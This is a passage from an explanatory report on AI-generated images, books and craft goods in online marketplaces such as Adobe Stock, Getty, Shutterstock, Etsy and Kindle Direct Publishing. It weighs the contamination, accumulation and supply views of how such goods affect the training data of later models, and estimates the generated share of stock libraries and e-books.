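# AI-Generated Goods in Online Marketplaces and the Quality of Training Data

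## Marketplaces, generated goods and training sets

An online marketplace is a website where many independent sellers offer goods to the public and the site's owner takes a share of each sale. Since late 2022, sellers have offered large numbers of goods made by generative AI models on these sites. A generative model is a program that produces text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. A *generated good* is an image, book, design or listing made wholly or mostly by such a model and put up for sale.

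Companies that build generative models also take material from marketplaces. Every model learns from a *training set* (or corpus), a very large collection of text or images, and these collections have long included stock pictures and books. A later model can therefore learn from goods that an earlier model made. Researchers call such material *generated data*, or synthetic data, whether developers include it deliberately or accidentally. Accidental inclusion is called *contamination*.

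### What the marketplaces sell

Stock image libraries, which license pictures that already exist rather than ones a client commissions, are the oldest of these marketplaces. Wolff (2025), in *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*, traces the business back to the 1920s. For decades, libraries kept leftover slides in file cabinets and lent them to picture researchers by post. They moved online around the turn of the century, with keyword search, and from the mid-2000s "microstock" sites such as iStock opened the trade to anyone with a decent digital camera. Customers usually pay once for a licence to use a file indefinitely, and the photographer keeps the copyright. Getty Images, which also runs iStock, charges from under a dollar to several hundred dollars for a licence and passes 15% to 45% of that to the contributor.

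Joining a stock marketplace takes little effort. Getty asks applicants for six sample files and aims to answer within a week. Adobe Stock is free to join. Contributors upload files with titles and keywords, and moderators check each file for technical quality, legal compliance and commercial appeal. Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* (2026) lists a 33% royalty for photographs and illustrations.

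Stock image libraries have different rules on generated images. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* (2026) accept them if the contributor ticks a box to declare them. Getty refuses any file that a contributor created or modified with a generative model, though it allows limited retouching with AI tools. Juniper (2026), in *"Always AI-free" says iStock*, pointed out that Getty's iStock promises customers that humans made every picture in its library, but encourages them to alter the pictures with AI. In a policy page last updated in April 2024, Shutterstock barred contributors from submitting generated images, but it also added images that customers made with its own generator to the library. Getty and Shutterstock had planned to merge, which might have aligned their rules. Ray (2026), in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*, reported that Getty abandoned the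 deal after a regulatory obstacle in the United Kingdom.

The main marketplace for books is Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service. Amazon's *Start publishing with KDP* lists novels, children's books, cookbooks, poetry and textbooks among the common types of book. Authors can publish e-books, paperbacks and hardcovers for free, and Amazon's *Welcome to Kindle Direct Publishing* promises a place in its stores within 72 hours and a royalty of up to 70%. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require authors to tell Amazon when a book contains text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even if they edited them heavily afterwards. Authors need not disclose AI that only helped them brainstorm, or correct and polish their own work. Any count based on authors' declarations therefore uses Amazon's definition of AI-generated content.

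Craft sites are the loosest category. Etsy, the most prominent, sells physical goods and also digital files, such as patterns or posters that buyers print at home. The version of Etsy's *Seller Policy* in force since July 2026 requires sellers to have made, designed, handpicked or sourced each item, and to mention in the listing any use of AI to create it. Etsy counts digital art that sellers generate with new technologies as a permitted kind of creative work. A generated good on Etsy may be only a file, or it may be a mug with a generated drawing on it, in which case the listing can show a real photograph of a real mug.

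### The cost of one more item

A novelist spends months on a book, and a photographer who wants to add a courtroom scene to a stock library has to find and pay for a courtroom or something that passes for one. Wolff lists travel, rented equipment, assistants, stylists, models and post-production as parts of a shoot, with the weather as a further risk. Someone with an image generator types a sentence, and each picture usually costs a few cents of computing or a small part of a monthly subscription.

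The effect on sellers is easiest to see as a small inequality. Let *n* be the number of sales a seller expects from an item, *r* what the seller earns on each sale, *c* the cost of making the item and *f* the fee for listing it. The item is worth listing when

*n* × *r* > *c* + *f*.

Suppose a shoot costs $300 and yields thirty saleable pictures, so that *c* is $10, and each licence brings the photographer $1. (The figures are invented, though the royalty is about a third of a $3 licence.) With no listing fee, each picture must sell more than ten times on average before the photographer makes a profit. If a generated picture costs five cents, one sale covers the cost of twenty, so the seller breaks even if the other nineteen never sell.

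Etsy charges $0.20 to list an item for four months, whether or not it sells, and takes 6.5% of each sale, according to its *Fees & Payments Policy*. Some new sellers also pay a one-time fee to open a shop. After the 6.5% fee, a seller keeps about $4.68 from a $5 digital poster before payment-processing charges, enough to cover the listing fees of 23 posters. The listing fee therefore discourages sellers from uploading a hundred thousand designs in the hope that a few will sell, but it has much less effect on a seller with a few hundred.

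These sums leave out the seller's time. Unless a program does it, someone still has to discard the failures, write the titles and fill in the forms. The marketplace's own costs do not fall in the same way, because a human moderator takes about as long to review a generated picture as a photograph. Adobe forbids contributors to submit several versions from the same prompt, which makes sense because its reviewers would otherwise have to look at all of them.

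When goods are this cheap to make, supply responds quickly. Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and H. Tai Lam of the University of California, Los Angeles studied a large stock site that began to accept generated images in December 2022. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports their finding that the number of images on offer jumped and that sellers who used AI accounted for almost all of the increase. The inequality also explains why the *catalogue share*, the proportion of items on offer that are generated, can differ widely from the *sales share*, the proportion of purchases that go to generated items. A catalogue can fill up with items that nobody buys, and a developer who copies the whole catalogue gets them along with the popular ones.

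### From listing to training set

Suppose a seller asks an image generator for a judge reading papers at her bench. The seller discards the versions with six-fingered hands, keeps one and uploads it to Adobe Stock with the title "Judge reviewing documents in courtroom" and the keywords: woman, fifties, robe, law, concentration, justice. The seller ticks one box to declare that a generative tool made the image and another to certify that the person in it is fictional. The correct content type is "Photos", which Adobe uses for any image that looks as if it came from a camera. Once a moderator approves the picture, it has a public page with a preview, a title and keywords.

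From there it can reach a developer in several ways. A web crawler, a program that visits pages one after another and stores what it finds, may copy the preview and the words next to it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, was trained on a collection of this type, which contains more than five billion pairs of images and captions from the internet. Wolff notes that programs assembled the collection without human curation. A crawler keeps the text its operator set it to keep, so if the seller's declaration is elsewhere on the page, the developer gets the picture of the judge without it.

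Developers can also pay for training data. Shutterstock licensed datasets from its library to OpenAI and the Korean company LG for training image generators. A buyer can get the full-size files and any keywords and declarations the library holds, if the contract covers them.

Adobe develops its own image generator, Firefly, and trains its AI on contributors' uploads, so it needs neither a crawler nor a licence from another company. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe's Promises to Creators* (2024) reported that contributors could not opt out, and that the bonus Adobe paid them for training use also covered generated uploads. If Adobe trains on the picture of the judge, it has the seller's declaration on file, so the picture is generated data but not contamination.

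The last route, through a buyer's website, is the hardest to trace. If a law firm licenses the picture and puts it on its home page above the words "Experience you can trust", a crawler finds an image of a judge with a caption that doesn't describe it. Nothing on the page connects the image with Adobe Stock, the seller or the declaration.

Developers rarely train on a copy as it stands, however it arrives. They first run filters that remove duplicates, very small images, offensive material and pictures whose captions do not fit them. Some developers add a *detector*, a program that estimates whether a text or image was generated. Detectors miss some generated items and wrongly mark some human-made items as generated. The second kind of error is called a *false positive*. A filter can also look for a *provenance record*, information attached to the file that states how, when and with what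 tool somebody made it. The seller's tick in the box is a *disclosure*, a statement to the marketplace that buyers may or may not see and that depends on the seller's honesty. A provenance record stays inside or alongside the file until someone takes a screenshot or saves the picture in a way that strips it.

If the picture of the judge passes the filters, it enters the training set with its caption. During training, a program adds random noise to the image, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption. After enough repetitions over enough pairs, the model can generate a new picture from pure noise and a caption.

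Crawlers can collect more of a craft good than of a book from its marketplace listing. The Amazon page for an e-book has the cover, the description and perhaps a sample. The full text is available only after purchase, so a developer who wants it has to obtain a copy of the file. The public page of an Etsy listing has nearly everything of use to a developer, since the photograph and description already make a captioned picture.

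### What developers want from such goods

Stock pictures are attractive as training data first because they have good captions. An ordinary picture on the web often has only a file name, a sentence about something else, or no text at all. Stock contributors have a financial reason to describe their pictures well, because buyers find pictures by searching. Their keywords cover what a picture shows, down to age, clothing and tattoos, as well as its mood and the idea it might illustrate. Stock pictures also meet technical standards. Getty asks applicants for at least three megapixels, and moderators have already rejected blurred and badly lit pictures. Books contain tens of thousands of consecutive words on one subject or story, which most web pages do not, so a language model can learn from them how a late chapter depends on an early one.

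A commercial stock picture normally comes with a signed release from any recognisable person in it and a contract with its maker, so a developer who licenses it knows whom to pay and faces less legal risk. Generated images weaken this advantage. Shutterstock said it rejected them from contributors partly because no individual could establish ownership of such an image. It also could not tell which model had made most of them, and so could not ensure that the artists whose work trained the model were paid.

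Whether a generated good lowers the quality of a training set depends on what one means by quality. Three properties are worth keeping apart.

*Faithfulness to the world* means that the items match reality, both individually and in their proportions. A picture of a judge with six fingers is wrong individually. Wrong proportions are harder to detect, because every picture in a set can look right on its own. Wolff cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images, in which only 3% of the people generated in response to requests for a judge looked like women, whereas 34% of American judges are women. She warns that a later model could pick up an exaggerated bias from such images, though this is a prediction and concerns the output of an early generator. Human-made stock images are not an unbiased baseline either, since stock libraries have spent years correcting searches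 that returned results skewed by race and gender.

*Variety* is the range of things a set covers, including rare ones. Twenty versions of one prompt add almost no variety, but generated goods as a class may still be varied. Goldberg and Lam found that generated images widened the choice for buyers on the stock site they studied. But they measured only one marketplace, and a training set that combines many sources could already contain what was new there.

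*Correct captions and metadata* accurately describe the item they are attached to. Generated pictures can do well here because each one begins as a description. But unlike most photographs, a generated picture titled "Lisbon harbour at dawn" may show a harbour that does not exist, and a model that trains on the pair learns something false about Lisbon. Metadata also includes an item's origin, which marketplace rules do not always cover. Adobe, for example, does not require contributors to declare that they used a generative tool to extend a photograph's background.

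The three can change in different directions within a single set, which is one reason researchers who measure different things report different results. Much of the argument about generated data concerns how the first two change over time. *Model collapse* is the loss of accuracy or variety over successive models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. Rare things tend to disappear first, because a model reproduces them less often than they occur in its training set, and the next model then has fewer examples to learn from.

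## Three views of what generated goods do to training data

Researchers disagree about what generated goods will do to the training sets of later models. Some expect contamination to make those models less accurate and their output less varied. Others think the damage will stay small, because developers keep the real data they already have and filter what they add to it. A third group, mostly economists, worries more that photographers, illustrators and writers will stop making the new work that models learn from. The computer scientists in this debate write about the whole web, not just marketplaces, while the economists have studied image sites directly.

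### Contamination

The best-known case for the contamination view comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They asked what would happen to later versions of GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, once such models had written much of the text online. Applied to marketplaces, their argument goes like this:

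1. Sellers put generated goods online in large and growing numbers.
2. Developers collect training data from the sites that sell those goods, or from pages that reuse them, without separating the generated items from the rest.
3. A model reproduces imperfectly what it learned, and rare things suffer most.
4. Each later model learns its predecessor's errors along with everything else, and adds errors of its own.

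Therefore later models lose rare things first, and after that accuracy and variety in general.

Shumailov and colleagues trace the imperfect copying to three causes. The main one is that a model's output is a finite sample, so something that turns up once in a million pictures will probably be missing from a sample of a hundred thousand. If a stock library has four photographs of a blind judge reading Braille, for example, an image generator trained on the library will almost never produce a similar picture when asked for "a judge at work". The second cause is that the model may be too simple in form for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. The third is that the training procedure has biases that would remain even with unlimited data.

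Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare things "early collapse". In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. They conclude that developers will need access to original, human-made data, and that such data will become more valuable. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article from the law and technology journal Harvard JOLT, examines the same concern from a legal perspective.

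Their main experiment used text. The usual reference for images is *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), in which Alemohammad and colleagues reported a similar decline in image generators. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count it among the early works that warned of the problem, though they think the warnings are excessive.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that mixing real data with generated data doesn't prevent model collapse. They assume that generated data differ from real data, that the difference does not shrink as developers collect more data, and that generated items make up a fixed share of the training set, however small. In the simplified models they analyze, part of the error then depends only on the size of the difference and the generated share, so more data reduces only the rest of the error. Giving real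 items more weight during training doesn't help either, unless it amounts to discarding nearly all the generated items.

Their definition of synthetic data is wider than usual and covers any training data whose distribution deviates from that of the real data used to test the model. A photograph of an actor posing as a judge could count as synthetic. The proof is therefore about misleading data in general, and might apply to a stock library that contains no generated images.

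Most of this work follows a single line of models, each learning from the one before. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Xiangyu Wang (2026) notes that many models draw on the same collections and add to them, which fairly describes a stock library. He borrows his equations from the study of epidemics, treating contamination as an infection that passes back and forth between collections and models. In his model, contamination persists when the product of the two infection rates exceeds the product of the two recovery rates. Recovery includes filtering, retraining on clean data, and retiring old collections and models. Within the ranges he assumed, the rate at which people detect and remove generated text mattered most. He presents those ranges as illustrative, not measured.

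### Accumulation

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the most alarming results describe something developers do not do. In the early experiments, researchers discarded all their data after each round and trained the next model only on the latest model's output. This set-up is known as *replacement*. In practice, the old photographs and books are still there when a developer trains the next model, and the generated items join them, a set-up known as *accumulation*. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared the two and found that the average error kept growing under replacement but levelled off under accumulation. Others later proved the same for simple models. The argument built on this result has three premises:

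1. Developers keep their real data, and generated data only adds to it.
2. When data accumulate, a model's average error on real data stays within a limit, even if the real share dwindles towards nothing.
3. Training sets keep growing, filters keep improving, and newer models produce better output than older ones.

Therefore generated goods will not ruin future models, although they may cost them some rare things.

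In some versions of the proof, the error stays limited only if the amount of generated data added to the set does not grow faster and faster from round to round. A marketplace where one more item costs a few cents to make could break that condition, at least for a while. Schaeffer and colleagues also had the largest laboratories in mind, which train on data from the whole web. Someone who builds an illustration model from one licensed library has much less real data.

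Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern the average error, others concern the loss of variety or of particular kinds of item, and one concerns the benefit of collecting more data. The average error, which statisticians call *population risk*, is the error over all the real data, with each kind of item weighted by how often it occurs. The blind judge is so rare that she barely affects this average, so a model can lose her completely while its average error stays almost the same.

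Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph because they defined collapse differently. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator got worse for several rounds and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the later models were worse than the one trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. At the end of 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* still noted that the field had no general definition of collapse.

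*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives another reason to distrust the average. Mathematicians average over many imagined repetitions of the sequence of models, but a developer goes through the sequence once. The average can look tolerable even when almost every sequence ends in models that have lost their diversity. The paper therefore defines collapse by probability. A sequence collapses if, after enough rounds, the latest model is almost certain to be at least some fixed distance from the truth, even when each round has plenty of data. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this point. They expect models to lose some of the rare data, but say that nobody knows how much or how quickly, and that the harm often falls on particular groups of people.

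In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove that models trained partly on generated data can still approach the true distribution, a more hopeful result than a limit on the error. In their set-up, each round adds new real data and new output from the latest model to everything collected before, and nobody knows which items are which. The models improve more slowly when the share of real data is small. Wang, Niu and Li also show that if the real data have a constant bias, the models converge on the biased version.

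This result differs from *Strong Model Collapse* because the two proofs make different assumptions about generated data, though both allow it to keep a fixed share of the training set. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that the gap between generated and real data stays open. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, each generated batch comes from the newest model, so the gap closes as the models improve. Which result applies to marketplaces therefore depends largely on whether newer generated goods come closer to real ones in the respects that matter for training. Finding out requires studying the goods, because each proof assumes an answer.

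Wang and colleagues treat generated data as random draws from the model, but marketplace sellers choose what to generate and upload. They discard images with obvious errors, such as a judge with six fingers, which narrows the gap between generated and real data. They also request images they expect to sell, which may widen it. A stock library could therefore contain far too many handshakes and sunsets even if the generator pictured courtrooms perfectly.

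### Supply

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) study competition on the stock site described earlier and mention training only briefly, in the introduction and conclusion. They reason that future models need new human-made work, but generated images compete with human-made ones for the same buyers and cost far less to make. Some of the people who lose sales produce less or leave, so the supply of original work for training may decline in the long run. Economists call this *crowding out*. The abstract of a talk Goldberg gave in May 2026, in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), broadens the concern to the sustainability of original creative work.

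In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. Illustrators uploaded less after the launch of a well-known image generator, and the decline was steeper for those who drew the characters that AI users favoured.

People may also hold work back because they object to its use in training, even if generated pictures never cost them a sale. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert of the University of Lausanne and four colleagues, examines this on Unsplash, a free stock photography site that released a set of its pictures for AI training in 2020, two years before generated images began to reach stock libraries in large numbers. Photographers who object can restrict access to existing pictures, change what they make, or stop making new work. According to *How AI could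 discourage the creativity it depends on*, from Esade, the business school of one of the co-authors, the output of later models could get worse without fresh and varied human-made material.

The argument depends on distinguishing the stock of everything people have made so far, which developers can store safely, from the flow of what people add each year. A 2022 copy of a photo library will always have its blind judge, but it has no picture of the 2024 Paris Olympics, and a model that learned only from that copy can't supply one. Developers who say they have kept their real data are talking about the stock.

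There are good objections to the supply view. People will keep taking everyday photographs whatever happens to stock libraries, so marketplaces matter only insofar as they offer what ordinary pictures lack, such as good captions, signed releases or unusual subjects. Artists who leave a site may also keep working elsewhere, where crawlers can't reach their pictures but a developer might pay for them. Goldberg and Lam themselves conclude that the people who left were mostly low-quality artists, by their measure of quality. If so, future training sets will have lost less than the number of departures suggests. But a dull photograph of a rare subject may sell badly and still be useful for training a model.

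### Common ground

The three arguments overlap more than the tone of the debate implies.

| Premise | Contamination | Accumulation | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated items are a growing share of what is online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that learn only from other models' output get worse | Yes | Yes | Not at issue |
| Keeping the old real data prevents serious harm | Not by itself | Yes | Not for anything new |
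| Filters can remove most generated items | Opinions differ | Opinions differ | Not at issue |
| New human-made work will keep arriving | Not at issue | Needed for full recovery | No |

Researchers who otherwise agree are divided over filtering. Schaeffer and colleagues count on better filters, while Wang and colleagues consider filtering impractical because generated content is hard to identify, and they designed their proof not to depend on it. *Strong Model Collapse*, which takes the opposing view, concludes that developers can avoid collapse only by removing all but a vanishing share of the generated data.

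The contamination and supply views can both be right. If a developer collects *G* generated items and *H* human-made ones in a year, the generated share is *G* / (*G* + *H*). The contamination view is about the growth of *G* and the supply view about the fall of *H*, and either one raises the share. Suppose that *G* and *H* are both 50, so that half the items are generated. If *H* falls to 25, the generated share rises to two thirds, although nobody has uploaded a single extra generated picture. (The figures are invented.)

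The two problems call for different remedies, though. A perfect filter would reduce *G* to zero and end the contamination, but it could not supply photographs that nobody took. Paying photographers to keep working would not remove generated pictures from a training set. The two problems can also produce the same symptom. If a model has forgotten a rare subject, it may have learned from too many generated pictures, or the only photographer who covered the subject may have given up.

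Only the modest form of the accumulation view is compatible with a falling supply of new work. If developers keep the old data, the average error may stay within its limit even when no new work arrives. The stronger result of Wang and colleagues, in which models keep approaching the truth, requires new real data in every round. It also assumes that the truth is fixed, but the world shown in stock pictures keeps changing.

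The remaining disputes are mostly about facts. The questions below follow a generated good from the shop into a model's training data and end with the people who compete with such goods.

1. How many of the stock images on offer are generated, and how many of those that buyers choose?
2. How many e-books are generated, on any definition that someone can apply to a whole catalogue?
3. What share of craft goods is generated, and can anyone count them when the listing shows a photograph of a real mug?
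4. Can marketplaces recognise generated goods, and do their labels and limits work?
5. Do the goods reach training sets, and in what quantity? If few of them do, the contamination argument may hold for the web and still not apply to marketplaces.
6. What does training on generated data do to a model when real data stay in the set, and does the gap between the two kinds of data close as models improve?
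7. Can developers' filters keep generated goods out, and how much human-made work do they throw away in the attempt?
8. Do people go on making new work, and can developers still get at it?

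## How many stock images are generated

Generated images are easiest to count on Adobe Stock, because Adobe accepts them from contributors and lets customers filter them out of searches. Robert Kneschke, a photo producer who writes a German-language blog about the trade, has tracked the numbers since 2023. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), he found 8.5 million generated images in May 2023, or 2.5% of the library, and 313 million by April 2025, against 342 million others. Personal View's *AI Flood on Adobe Stock*, a summary of his work, gives the share on 8 April 2025 as 47.85% and dates Adobe's decision to accept generated images to December 2022. Generated images therefore grew to nearly half of the library in about 28 months, while the other half took about 20 years to build up, counting from the founding of Fotolia, the company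 that became Adobe Stock.

### Counting with the search filter

Anyone can make a count like this. Adobe's search page shows the number of results, and a filter separates generated items from the rest. A visitor can search the whole library with and without the filter, then calculate the share of generated items from the two totals.

Bauernschmitt (2026), in *Image Market*, reports a search at 12:25 on 9 March 2026 that returned 894,353,299 results, of which 432,500,777 were AI-generated. Lars Bauernschmitt teaches at the Hannover University of Applied Sciences and runs a regular survey of the German picture trade. The May 2024 figure in the table also comes from Kneschke, and Mireles quotes it only as a percentage in *Is AI Replacing Stock Photos?*

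| Date | Generated | All others | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | about 331 million (calculated from the share) | 2.5% |
| May 2024 | not given | not given | 15% |
| April 2025 | 313 million | 342 million | 48% |
| March 2026 | 432.5 million | 461.9 million | 48% |

The early figures are consistent with each other. If there were still between 331 and 342 million other images in May 2024, a 15% share means about 60 million generated ones. Adobe would then have added about 250 million generated images over the next eleven months, an average of 23 million a month. Kneschke reported that Adobe accepted more than 29 million a month in January and February 2025, so the pace was still rising.

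Meanwhile the rest of the library hardly grew, with a net increase of between about 4 and 17 million images over two years. The range is wide because the 331 million is based on a rounded figure, 2.5%, and is uncertain by several million. Generated images made up at least 94% of the library's growth. Goldberg and Lam found the same pattern at a large stock site. The net increase doesn't show how many photographs contributors uploaded, since moderators may have rejected many of them and contributors may have deleted old ones.

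The share seems to have stayed the same between April 2025 and March 2026, but this doesn't show that it has levelled off, because the two figures may not measure the same things.

Bauernschmitt's total covers every search result, which may include videos and templates, while Kneschke's figures cover only images. This difference could explain why the number of "other" items rose by 120 million in eleven months after barely changing for two years. If the library held about 350 million other images in March 2026, and nearly all the generated results were images, about 55% of its images would be generated.

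The number of generated items is less sensitive to this problem, and its growth slowed. It rose by about 120 million in eleven months, or 11 million a month, well under half the rate of early 2025. Adobe introduced upload limits in May 2025.

### Missing labels and Adobe's objection

The filter relies on contributors ticking a box to declare that an image is generated. Generated images that aren't declared are counted with the rest, so the method undercounts them. The 342 million are the items that nobody declared as generated. PetaPixel's description of them as "actual photographs" is therefore too generous, and so is Kneschke's own phrase, "normal works".

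Customers have complained about generated images in their search results. PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites 'Unusable'* (2025) quotes an in-house designer who kept finding generated images with the "exclude" filter on and recognised them by their unfinished edges when editing them in Illustrator. In *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* ("AI images without labelling", 2025), a post on Adobe's forum, a photographer complained of countless generated pictures in a search for photographs only. Neither complaint gives a rate. People also misjudge pictures by eye, and a clumsy vector drawing made by a person can have odd edges too.

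Even a low rate of undeclared generated items would matter for the headline finding, because the declared share is so close to half. On the March 2026 figures, generated items would be the majority if contributors had failed to declare 14.7 million of them, about 3% of the items not marked as generated. The undeclared items would be concentrated among recent uploads, since most unmarked items were already in the library by May 2023.

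Adobe disputes Kneschke's percentage, but its spokesperson's statement to PetaPixel gave no alternative figure and dealt mostly with submission policies and the discovery of "unique, high-impact work". Adobe may have good reason to dispute it, since a results counter built for shoppers may not be exact and the share depends on whether the total includes videos and templates. But Kneschke and Bauernschmitt both used numbers that Adobe displays publicly, and Adobe has not explained what is wrong with them.

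### What other libraries admit

Adobe has a higher share of generated images than any other large library, mainly because of its admission rules. According to its contributor FAQ as of June 2026, Adobe accepts generated images, vector drawings and videos if contributors declare them as such. It does not accept them in its Illustrative Editorial Collection, which shows real brands as they appear in the physical world. Titles and keywords may not suggest that a generated picture shows an actual news event.

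Getty and its subsidiary iStock refuse generated uploads. Chris Dwyer, Getty's head of creative for the Asia-Pacific region, told Buaya (2025), in *Our library is free of AI*, that an inspection team checks submissions for AI use. The rule was still in place in October 2026, when Juniper contrasted iStock's promise with its AI tools, which can remove a background or change what a photograph shows.

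The promise is compatible with the tools because it covers the images contributors submit, while the tools change the images customers download. Getty also sells its own image generator, including to small businesses through iStock. Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery* assures customers that nobody else can license the pictures they generate. These pictures never enter the catalogue, so they can't raise its share of AI-generated images, but they may well end up on customers' websites, where crawlers can find them.

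Shutterstock bars generated uploads too, but it adds images its customers generate to the catalogue. In March 2026, Bauernschmitt found 9.1 million generated items among Shutterstock's 542.9 million, or 1.7%. Most of them are probably customers' images.

Smaller agencies hold hardly any generated images. Of the twelve agencies that told Bauernschmitt the size of their libraries, ten offered none, one had 50 and one had 3,000, out of 20.7 million pictures in all. Professional photographers also reported few, with 3,527 generated images among the men's 10.4 million and 112 among the women's 2.4 million. He recruited both groups through trade associations, and the picture agency of dpa, Germany's main news agency, paid for the survey. People who upload thousands of generated images are unlikely to belong to a photographers' association, so the survey covers the established trade and not the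 sellers who filled Adobe Stock.

Bauernschmitt also estimated the whole supply open to German customers at 2.63 billion pictures. By his figures, about 442 million of them (17%) are generated, and Adobe holds 98% of those. The total is rough because he counts a photograph again each time its maker offers it through another agency, and he leaves out free libraries. He also lists 444 million pictures for the British library Alamy in his text but 323 million in a footnote, though the lower number would raise the generated share by less than one percentage point. Much of the total is news photography, which generated images can't replace. About 85% of Getty's 273 million pictures, for example, are editorial. The generated share must therefore be higher than 17% among pictures meant for advertisements and brochures.

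### What buyers license

None of these counts shows how often anyone buys a generated image. The sales share depends on the catalogue share *c* and on how often a generated item sells compared with another item, a ratio written here as *k*:

sales share = *c* × *k* / (*c* × *k* + 1 − *c*).

With *c* at 48%, generated images make up about 8% of sales if each sells a tenth as often as other images (*k* = 0.1), and about 65% if each sells twice as often. Adobe has not published *k*, and Mireles found few public statistics on what sells. *k* may be low because many generated images are near-copies of one another and some customers filter out all generated images. But it could be higher because sellers who can make a picture for a few cents can follow demand closely.

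Which share matters for training data depends on how a developer gets the images. A developer who licenses the whole library gets generated images in proportion to their share of the catalogue. A crawler that collects pictures from the websites of law firms and dentists gets a proportion closer to the generated share of sales, plus any images those firms generated themselves.

Adobe's accounts show only that its stock business as a whole is shrinking. In September 2024, the head of Adobe Stock wrote in a post for Adobe (2024) that demand for content had been growing at an accelerated rate for 18 months. But in March 2026, David Wadhwani, who runs Adobe's creativity and productivity business, told investors in the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that traditional stock had seen "a steeper decline than we expected". Daniel Durn, then the chief financial officer, called the shrinking part the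 "traditional, standalone" stock business, which suggests that he left out stock pictures sold as part of other products.

Shantanu Narayen, the chief executive, put that business at about $450 million, less than 2% of Adobe's annual recurring revenue, which is the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts. He said total recurring revenue had grown 10.9% in a year and would have grown about 11.2% without stock. Given Adobe's total of $26.06 billion, these figures imply that the stock business shrank by roughly 4%, from about $468 million a year earlier, though rounding in the two growth rates alone could put the fall anywhere from zero to 8%. A small fall over the year could still include a steep one in the latest quarter.

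Narayen's explanation was that customers like to start from a piece of content, and that this content is increasingly generated. Adobe (2026) reported in June that annual recurring revenue from Firefly, its own generator, was approaching $300 million, up from just over $250 million in March. Firefly also makes video and audio, so not all of that money would otherwise have gone to stock pictures.

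Generated images can replace stock photographs in two ways. A customer may license a generated picture from Adobe Stock instead of a photograph, which raises generated images' share of sales and leaves Adobe's stock revenue about the same. Or the customer may generate a picture and license nothing, which lowers that revenue but doesn't directly affect the share. The decline that Adobe's managers described is evidence of the second kind of replacement.

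*Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), the UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) review of the planned merger, found that a material proportion of customers already used some content that AI had generated or modified. A quarter of the stock customers surveyed expected to use generative AI considerably more over the next two years. They were customers of Getty and Shutterstock, which both reject AI-generated uploads, so their answers are weak evidence about who buys generated pictures on Adobe Stock. The CMA also found that Adobe had been growing relative to both companies, so it is unlikely that Adobe's lost stock customers simply moved to them.

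In Bauernschmitt's survey, 65% of advertising and public relations buyers expected to buy less archive material because of AI, compared with 40% of those in journalism. Of the media surveyed, 23.6% had unintentionally published a generated image, up from 18.6% a year earlier. Some generated images are therefore reaching the web through buyers who mistake them for photographs, though the survey did not establish where the buyers got them.

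### Figures that would settle the share

Adobe could settle most of this from records it must already keep. Calculating the generated share of its catalogue requires a monthly count of items accepted and removed, broken down by whether they were declared as AI-generated and by whether they are photographs, illustrations, vectors or videos. A breakdown by subject would also help developers, since a library can be 48% generated overall but 90% generated for "judge".

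To let readers calculate the AI-generated share of sales, Adobe would have to publish the number of licences sold each month, including subscription downloads, for items declared as AI-generated and for those not declared. It must already know which items sold, because it pays contributors a royalty on licensed items. If it also published how many items in each group have sold at least once, readers could calculate how much of the catalogue has never sold.

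Estimating how many undeclared images are generated requires a new measurement. Adobe could draw 2,000 undeclared items at random from those accepted since December 2022 and ask the contributors for evidence of how they made them, such as original camera files or layered drawings. If 5% were generated, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. Adobe would have to separately count contributors who didn't reply, because those who concealed that their images were generated are less likely to answer.

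## How many e-books are generated

Nobody can count generated books the way Kneschke counted generated pictures, by switching a search filter on and off, because Amazon asks authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't show buyers the answers. Two teams have run books through a detector instead, with very different results. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found AI text in more than half of the e-books released on Amazon in 2025. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found a substantial amount of it in a fifth of the self-published novels released since January 2023. Both teams used a detector from the same company, so most of the gap probably comes from which books they chose and what they counted.

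### All categories on Amazon

Economists Imke Reimers of Cornell and Joel Waldfogel of the University of Minnesota searched Amazon for English-language e-books in each of its 30 categories, month by month from 2020 to 2025, and recorded the number of results. Amazon rounds large totals to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven biggest categories they searched 148 subcategories instead and added up the results. They counted about ten million new e-books over the six years. Authors released roughly 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month at the peak in late 2025.

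Growth varied by category. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books. The education and teaching category shrank slightly.

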